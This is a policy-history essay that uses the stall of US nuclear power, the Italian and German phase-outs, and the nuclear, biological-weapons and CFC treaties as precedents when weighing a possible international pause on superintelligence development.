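Most airlines gave up Concorde before spending much on it, but American electricity companies went much further with nuclear power before pulling back. They ordered 143 reactors between 1970 and 1974, and eventually cancelled almost half of all the reactors they had ever ordered. No national law required the cancellations, so the American case is a stall rather than a ban. Italian voters and German ministers did decide to stop using nuclear power, while France, South Korea and China kept building reactors.

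A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting quickly, but the fuel keeps giving off heat long afterwards. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Builders therefore must install cooling systems that work even in a badly damaged plant, which adds heavily to the cost.

### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

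The yearly figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a publication of the US government's energy statistics agency.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Nuclear share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 3.1% |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 6.1% |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9.0% |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9.4% |
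| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 11.8% |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 12.5% |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 11.3% |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 11.0% |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 11.9% |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 12.6% |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, years before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor's core melted. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost* reports that companies had deferred 70 reactors by September 1974. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled 53.

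*Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, says that delays and costs shot up after the Three Mile Island accident and that "as a result, the United States stopped building nuclear plants". That fits the 71 cancellations from 1979 onwards, but it can't explain why companies had stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident.

Nuclear power's share of American electricity kept growing long after the orders stopped, because a plant takes years to build. The number of working reactors peaked at 112 in 1990, and the share has been around 20 per cent since the early 1990s. Worldwide, nuclear power's share peaked at about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s and had fallen to about 9 per cent by 2023.

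### Less demand and dearer money

Between 1966 and 1972, American forecasters expected peak demand for electricity to grow by about 7 per cent a year or more. At 7 per cent, demand doubles in ten years, so a company had to plan to double its capacity in that time. Then the 1973 oil embargo pushed up fuel prices and slowed the economy. By 1982, forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a company would need only about a third more capacity in ten years, and the plants it had already started might be enough.

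High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than other power plants. Construction accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, while fuel accounts for up to 70 per cent of the cost of electricity from gas, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). The interest rate on new bonds from electricity companies with good credit rose from 4.7 per cent in 1965 to 13.4 per cent in 1980. Construction also slowed. The quickest plants of the late 1960s took four years, but by the mid-1970s most took ten to fifteen.

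Longer construction times and higher interest rates compounded each other. If a company spends evenly throughout construction, interest adds about 10 per cent to the cost over four years at the 1965 rate, and about 100 per cent over ten years at the 1980 rate. Part of the increase only reflected inflation, but state regulators were slow to let companies raise their prices to match.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists the reasons for the 100 cancellations it counted through 1982. The reasons come from regulators' written decisions or from the companies. Lower demand forecasts contributed to 52 cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and changing regulation to 38, though no company gave regulation as the only reason. In 18 cases another source of power had become cheaper, and in six a state refused permission. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations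 and Delays* (1980), by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, also put slower growth in demand first among five causes.

Lower demand cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have hurt every kind of power plant. Companies cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in those years but only about 23,000 megawatts of coal, oil and gas capacity. Nuclear plants took longer to build, cost 30 to 100 per cent more than coal plants, and had less predictable final costs, so companies short of money cancelled them first. Regulation was partly responsible for the long construction times and unpredictable costs, so it probably mattered more than its place on the list suggests.

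### Why the plants cost more

Companies ordered reactors without knowing what they would cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, roughly 70 large reactors, before the first full-scale plants of the two main types were running. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

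Researchers disagree about whether nuclear power always becomes more expensive as countries build more of it. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. It compares overnight costs, which exclude interest paid during construction. American costs rose far faster than most others, while South Korean costs fell continuously. The paper concludes that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend" in the technology. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study, published under the same title, notes that South Korea began with large imported reactors and that a single company designs, builds, owns and runs all the country's plants.

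Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the original paper uses overnight costs, which leave out interest, and that it selects its data. The first objection is right if the question is what a plant costs its owner, since interest alone could double the bill, but overnight cost better measures how much extra work and material went into a plant. The second objection does more to weaken the South Korean result, because the country's utility supplied the figures and nobody independent has audited them.

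In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) estimated the learning rate for 107 American plants. Engineers usually assume that the unit cost C falls as total capacity x grows, according to C = a·x^(−b), where a and b are constants. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. For the American plants it was minus 115 per cent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by about 2.15. Repeating a design did not lower costs either, and for three of the four most common designs the first plant was the cheapest.

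About 72 per cent of the cost increase for one standard design between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the reactor or other equipment. Workers also became less productive. In one survey of six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or for another crew to get out of the way.

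To estimate how much of this was due to safety rules, they studied the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of that rise to safety staff, including government inspectors, interfering with work on site. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and development, mainly a new design with much thicker steel, and most of the rest came from other losses of productivity.

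The Institute for Progress reports the first figure as regulation's share of the whole cost increase between 1976 and 1988. The figure covers one building over 41 years, and that building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. It probably understates the effect of regulation, since rules also influenced the new design and the lost productivity. The data also start in 1976, after orders had collapsed, so they help to explain why companies did not return to nuclear power but are little evidence of why they left.

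France is a useful comparison because it had stable rules, one state-owned utility and little effective opposition. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) gives these averages for France's 58 reactors, in order of construction. Costs are in thousands of 1998 francs per kilowatt.

| Series | Reactors | Built | Months to build | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4.9 |
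| CP1 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11.0 to 13.3 |

Grubler blames the cost increase on the move to larger reactors, the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one, and an abrupt slowdown after 1981, when France found it had built too much capacity. He thinks safety improvements had little to do with it. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, which uses later figures from the French state auditors, found that earlier studies had overstated the increase and that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type.

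Repeating a design seems to have saved money in France but not in the United States. French plants also took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a sample of American plants. The most likely explanation is that American builders often had to change a plant's design during construction, while French builders could finish the plant as designed.

### How the rules tightened: the Vogtle plant

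Those changes produced the regulatory ratchet, in which rules tighten after each scare and rarely loosen. The number of government guides on how to design and build reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New rules often applied to plants already under construction, so crews had to remove finished work and redo it.

Paperwork also grew. At Diablo Canyon in California, when a pipe got in the way of another component, workers had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing before they could move the pipe. This happened thousands of times.

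The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are a later example. Their manufacturer, Westinghouse, had spent seven years seeking approval for the design when it had to change the containment building in 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had decided after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the building must withstand an aircraft strike. The Institute for Progress reports that observers blame this change for delays and extra costs at Vogtle and at a twin project in South Carolina. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and by 2020 the estimate for Vogtle had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

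Vogtle had problems besides the aircraft rule. Workers placed reinforcing steel incorrectly, which caused a six-month delay, and one contractor was unprepared for nuclear work. The stall had made later plants harder to build, because Americans had started almost no reactors for three decades and few companies had recent experience.

Many of the rules also had good reasons. Reactor designers had not considered earthquakes until engineers studied a proposed plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Experts had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely before one happened at Three Mile Island. Regulation can ratchet up even if no single rule is foolish. AI Impacts thinks regulators face the same lopsided blame as the boards that approve medical trials, which gives them more reason to add a rule than to remove one.

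AI Impacts also writes that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. That seems too strong, since it attributes nearly the whole increase to regulation, while Eash-Gates and colleagues found large losses from other causes. Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to blame regulation too much when they write, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that it destroyed the industry. It would be fairer to say that regulation made reactors slow and unpredictable to build just as companies were running short of money and needed fewer plants.

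### Protests, lawsuits and accidents

Opposition to American reactors is about as old as the industry. Local protesters defeated the Bodega Bay plant in the early 1960s, and their successors built national organisations. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court required the government to assess the environmental effects of each new reactor before licensing it. In 1976 California imposed a moratorium on approving sites for new plants until the federal government had solved the problem of nuclear waste. The moratorium contributed to the cancellation of two projects.

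Courts were less effective at changing the plants themselves. Cohen (1979) analysed licensing cases since 1966 and found that opponents' interventions greatly affected costs and the licensing process, but could not force major design changes. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in places with stronger environmental attitudes and policies. The author calls this evidence suggestive and wants larger samples.

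AI Impacts leaves open whether activists deliberately used regulation to make reactors unaffordable or the NRC had no reason to care whether anyone built them. Only the first would give campaigners a strategy to copy.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months. It then required approved state and local evacuation plans before a new plant could open. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports, using data from Lovering and colleagues, that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, so the difference in cost mostly reflects redesign and repeated work.

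The Shoreham plant on Long Island, one of the worst affected, was on course by 1980 to cost at least five times the first estimate, according to NRRI (1980), a study of cost overruns in power plants. Shoreham received its full-power licence only in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted. In the 1980s, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider", though it added that other plants were producing reliable, cheap electricity.

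### Italy and Germany chose to stop

Public fear had its clearest effect in Europe, where voters and governments could act on it directly. In 1987, a year after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, Italy held a referendum on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 per cent of the vote on each. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called the decision a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and began planning new reactors. In 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

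That second vote came shortly after an earthquake and tsunami had caused meltdowns at Fukushima. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, and estimates of future cancer deaths range from zero to a few hundred. Even so, Angela Merkel's government, which had earlier reversed a previous government's plan for a slow phase-out, decided to close every German reactor by 2022. The invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

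Merkel's ban came after a long stall. The German anti-nuclear movement had begun with local opposition to a plant at Wyhl and later produced the Green Party, and no company had started building a reactor in Germany since 1982. Nuclear power supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010, so the exit was expensive, but there were no half-built plants to abandon. Italy's nuclear industry had been smaller than Germany's.

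France, by contrast, announced a reactor programme after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate, and anti-nuclear protests had little effect. It still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. South Korea also kept building reactors and had aimed to get 60 per cent of its electricity from them, but the share stayed at about 30 per cent after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima and later restarted some.

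By 2023 China and India were each building ten or more reactors, though nuclear power supplied only a small part of their electricity. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* credits China's and South Korea's success to building the same mature designs repeatedly. Keeping a design stable is easier when a single utility or government controls the programme. All the countries that kept building on a large scale had nearly that degree of central control, while American orders came from dozens of separate companies.

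### What the restraint cost

In a case study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger estimates what the United States gives up each year by making nuclear power too expensive to build. He assumes that 20 per cent of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, could move from coal or gas to nuclear power. He also assumes that under different rules nuclear electricity would cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal electricity and about the same as gas electricity.

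The $20 saving per megawatt-hour comes from two rough calculations. The first uses an estimate that nuclear electricity could cost as little as $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. The second starts from a current American price of $150, of which about 80 per cent, or $120, pays for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, which would cut the $120 to $30 and the total to $60, compared with $70 to $160 for coal. Saving $20 on each of 800 million megawatt-hours comes to $16 billion a year.

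He then adds air pollution and climate change, using death rates of 25 per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, and a value of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Each year, if nuclear power replaced | Direct savings | Climate damage avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 |
| Gas | About nothing | $20 billion | 2,000 |

The money totals in both rows, and the deaths in the coal row, exceed AI Impacts' summary ranges of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The coal row is probably too high for today, because coal supplied only about 20 per cent of American electricity in 2022 and nuclear power would have to replace every coal plant in the country. It may be more accurate for earlier decades, when coal supplied much more. The direct savings depend partly on the unaudited South Korean costs. The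 estimate of lives lost is more reliable, because coal kills so many more people than nuclear power that even a large error would leave a big gap.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also finds that the benefits forgone worldwide were substantial. Costs had been falling quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s, and he treats the end of that trend as a disruption of the move away from fossil fuels. His estimate requires a stronger assumption than Heninger's, that the early trend would have continued. The US Department of Energy found that companies were ordering plants before they knew the real costs, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

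For Germany, Heninger relies on a study of closing half the country's reactors. It estimates that the closures added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution each year. It estimates the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents at about $0.2 billion a year.

### The five tests

Nuclear power was feasible, and it was valuable to countries that wanted cheap power or less imported oil, but less so to the companies that cancelled their reactors. In 1982 the Energy Information Administration expected new nuclear plants to have a clear cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states. Much of what the United States gave up was cleaner air, which no electricity company could sell. The German government, which is responsible for public health as well as electricity, gave up more by its own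 choice.

Concern about harm was clearly the cause in Italy and Germany. It was only part of the cause in the United States, where fear of accidents worked mostly through rules that raised costs, at a time when weak demand and high interest rates were already discouraging new plants. Advocates of pausing AI can still cite the American case to show that a large, strategically important industry can slow down for decades, but it is a poor guide to planning a pause because nobody planned the slowdown.

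Germany closed its reactors but neighboring France kept its own, so Germans still face some risk from an accident there. Closing only some reactors still reduces the danger, because two plants are roughly twice as risky as one, but the risk from superintelligence may not scale this way. The stall in nuclear power also did not eliminate nuclear weapons, which are a more dangerous use of the same physics.

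The stall lasted for decades. No company finished a reactor that it began building in the United States between 1978 and 2013, and Italy has had no working nuclear plant since 1990. Interest in new reactors has since revived.

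## What have international treaties stopped?

Germany could close its reactors without waiting for France, but a state that gives up a weapon alone may be vulnerable to a rival that keeps it. Critics of an AI pause often conclude that rival states never give up an advantage. The main evidence against them is the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, which had very different results.

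### The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful".

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation*, by Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, traces the warning to a secret study from Kennedy's defence secretary. The study listed eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. China and Israel had it by then, and India and South Africa built it later, though South Africa then dismantled its six weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Pakistan and North Korea were not on the list but also built the bomb, and nine countries have it today. SIPRI's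 *World nuclear forces*, from a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts their combined arsenals at about 12,187 weapons at the start of 2026.

Moeed Yusuf surveyed decades of forecasts and found that nuclear weapons consistently spread more slowly than experts had predicted. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it was physically able to. This was a version of the claim that their spread was inevitable, and it rested on three or four cases.

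Abandoned programmes are better evidence of restraint than failed forecasts, since the forecasters may have been alarmist. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, the low end of Matthijs Maas's range of 31 to 38. About half of the 31 stopped before launching a programme. Of the 16 that launched one (Bleek's publisher gives 17), ten acquired weapons. A state that has spent heavily on a weapon seems much harder to turn back, though the states that launched programmes were probably also the ones that wanted the bomb most.

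### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, with no timetable. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. A member can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea left in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

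Inspection is mostly bookkeeping. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either requires special plants. Each treaty member without the bomb declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare these accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. Small discrepancies matter because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

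Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a weakness: they covered only what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme. Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but it binds only the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. A state can also enrich uranium openly for peaceful purposes and stop just short of a weapon without breaking any rule.

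The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found on 12 June 2025 that Iran was breaching its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council. Inspectors may visit the Bushehr power reactor but not the bombed sites, so they cannot verify what has happened to the nuclear material in them.

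Iran was still a member of the NPT in November 2026, although its parliament was debating whether to leave, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. In *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, a former Iranian negotiator explains that officials fear inspectors' findings would reach the United States and Israel and guide further attacks. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it has also led to inspectors losing most of their access.

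The wider treaty is under strain too. The members' review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute this to disputes among a few states, including Iran and the United States.

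### How much credit the treaty deserves

Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". He thinks most states weighed the pros and cons of the bomb and decided against it. Other measures changed that calculation. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the alarmed exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under inspection. The United States promised to defend allies that did without the bomb and put pressure on those that wavered. South Korea dropped a secret programme in the 1970s under that pressure. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

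During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts judged that agreements could restrain nuclear programmes but not stop a determined government, according to declassified estimates published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. North Korea signed such agreements and later built nuclear weapons anyway.

Fear that nuclear weapons would spread seems to have helped prevent their spread. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civilian nuclear programmes seldom led to bombs partly because governments had worried since the 1940s that they would. Those governments made secret weapons programmes easier to detect and sanctions more painful, so the prediction was to some extent "a self-defeating prophecy". The failed forecasts are therefore poor evidence that today's warnings about AI are exaggerated, or that AI will turn out well without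 similar vigilance.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, germs sprayed from aircraft had infected caged monkeys on barges far downwind. But germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it was giving up little. It also stood to gain if others followed, because officials worried that American research would teach poorer countries to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

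The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. The treaty does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

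The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian research institutes and factories. Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but outsiders learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

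Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet germ-weapons program, because a vaccine factory and a germ-weapons factory use much the same equipment, and staff can destroy a culture in hours. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest companies. When nobody can check a ban, a government that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating.

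The convention still has some value, since nearly every state has joined and none openly claims a right to these weapons. However, the American government says that Russia and North Korea have programmes today, and the convention gives other members no good way to check.

### CFCs: a profitable product that the world gave up

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. They were cheap, non-toxic and so stable that they drifted intact into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from that light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists in California, described the danger in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring.

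Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members then tightened it repeatedly, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

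Substitutes made this possible, though they still needed development. DuPont, the American company that produced the most CFCs, had shelved its search for substitutes around 1980 because they would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. The prospect of strict rules created a market, and companies then developed the substitutes quickly.

The CFC industry was slow to support regulation. DuPont resisted it for years before backing international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell substitutes. American producers also feared that their own government would restrict them while European competitors carried on, so they had a reason to want a treaty that would bind those competitors too.

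The Montreal Protocol used trade penalties to put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them or import their CFC-filled refrigerators. As membership grew, countries outside the treaty lost both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries that joined also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from rich countries to pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards.

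States had little to gain by cheating on the Montreal Protocol. The American government estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than giving up CFCs would cost, even if the United States acted alone. Some firms still cheated, and from about 2013 factories in eastern China illegally made a CFC for use in foam. Air-sampling stations detected the extra gas, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell within a few years.

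The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs is the closest any treaty has come to stopping a commercial technology everywhere, but consumers hardly noticed because their refrigerators still worked. The industry was also small. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion and compares it with the $4 trillion stock-market value of the chip designer Nvidia in August 2025. The comparison is loose, since stock-market value reflects profits expected over many years, but the gap is very large by any measure.

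### Did states give up only what they did not need?

Two smaller bans support the sceptics. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army was known to have used them in battle. A Chinese company had just put one on sale, so the weapon was feasible. But armies kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and they had many other ways to disable an enemy. The 1977 convention on weather warfare followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon over Vietnamese supply routes by seeding clouds. Nobody could say how much extra rain the seeding had produced. The convention covers only changes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so it may not apply to small-scale cloud seeding.

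The sceptics are right about these two, and largely right about the American renunciation of germ weapons. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built a huge biological arsenal, so states don't always give up weapons they don't need. The objection also doesn't fit South Korea, which faced a hostile neighbour across a heavily armed border and started a secret programme to build a bomb. It stopped because losing American protection would have been worse than going without a bomb.

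Giving up nuclear weapons can also be risky. In the 1990s Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads left on its territory, partly in return for security assurances from Russia, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Russia had controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine did not give up a working arsenal. Even so, a government considering a similar deal today is likely to think of Ukraine.

### What campaigners take from the treaties

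In his treaty proposal, Andrea Miotti argues that outsiders could monitor work on superintelligence because, like building a nuclear bomb, it requires a large and visible industrial process, with data centres that use as much power as small cities and a narrow chip supply. Following the nuclear precedent, members would also verify one another's compliance and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build superintelligence. He thinks such a group could hold together because no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower every government.

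He cites the absence of nuclear war since 1945. The small number of nuclear states would support his argument better, though it would also remind readers that nine states have the bomb.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, takes a darker view of the same history. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the defence think tank RUSI, he writes that avoiding nuclear disaster took statecraft, luck and "occasionally the narrowest of margins". He recalls that physicists on the wartime bomb project calculated whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because they found it extraordinarily unlikely. He says AI scientists are offering no such reassurance. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition. If Browne is right that luck played a part, eighty years without nuclear war is weaker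 evidence for treaties than Miotti suggests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that rival leaders who understood superintelligence would not want to cheat on a ban, since superintelligence would kill them too. They admit that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. Their argument therefore depends on persuading leaders that the danger is close to certain. They also cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement, but do not consider the loss of inspection that followed.

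Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear rules relied on a worldwide consensus about one destructive use, whereas AI has countless ordinary uses. They add that even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually. The first difference is a serious obstacle to a treaty. The second may make a pause easier, because a country that stopped at today's models could keep using them.

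Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a narrower claim than the other campaigners, that the pieces of a treaty exist. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on ways to verify each other's arsenal cuts, the IAEA inspects plants in dozens of countries, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand an inspection of another. He thinks an AI treaty would still be harder because governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and because AI systems become both more useful and more dangerous as they grow more powerful. He adds that most people already regarded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous.

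He admits that verifying a ban on AI research is one of the weakest parts of his plan. The Soviet germ programme suggests that he is right to worry. Large data centres may be hard to hide, like uranium plants, but a small team working on better algorithms would be easier to hide, like a laboratory inside Biopreparat.

### The five tests

| Treaty | Feasible? | Valuable to those who gave it up? | Stopped over harm? | Bound everyone who mattered? | Lasted? |
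|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes, for some states | Partly | No, nine states have the bomb | Yes, with one withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, with technical trouble | Little, for nuclear states | Partly | No, the Soviet Union cheated | On paper |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, until substitutes arrived | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Little | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
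| Weather warfare | Yes, but of uncertain effect | Disputed | Partly | Apparently | Yes |

The Montreal Protocol has worked best, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better than its early critics expected. Both offered countries something in place of what they gave up, such as new refrigerants or civilian reactors, and many non-nuclear states also had an ally's protection. Both had ways to detect cheating and put non-members at a disadvantage, and both began weak and grew stronger as members learned more. The Biological Weapons Convention had almost none of these features, and a state that wanted to cheat could do so for nearly two decades.

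Both treaties also had powerful backers who expected to gain from them. DuPont hoped to sell the substitutes, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons while working to keep other countries from getting them. A ban on superintelligence would have to work differently, because the United States and China, the countries closest to building it, would give up the most.

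## Have the restrained technologies come back?

No treaty requires the restraints on nuclear power and supersonic flight, and since 2024 governments and companies have been trying to end them. Some governments have also relaxed their rules on gene-edited crops, and a few start-ups want to edit human embryos. Announcements are weak evidence that a technology has returned, because presidents set targets decades ahead and companies take orders for machines they have not finished designing. In late 2026, far more had been announced than had been permitted, built or sold.

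### Nuclear power: targets, contracts and one plant nearly running

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, one of which set a goal of raising American capacity from about 100 gigawatts (GW) to 400 GW by 2050. Kaufman calculates in *13 takeaways from Trump's executive orders on nuclear power* that this would require about a dozen new AP1000s, the Westinghouse model used at Vogtle, every year for 25 years. American companies ordered more than twice as many reactors a year in the early 1970s, but they later cancelled many of them. The new target counts only running reactors, so companies would also have to replace any old ones that close before 2050.

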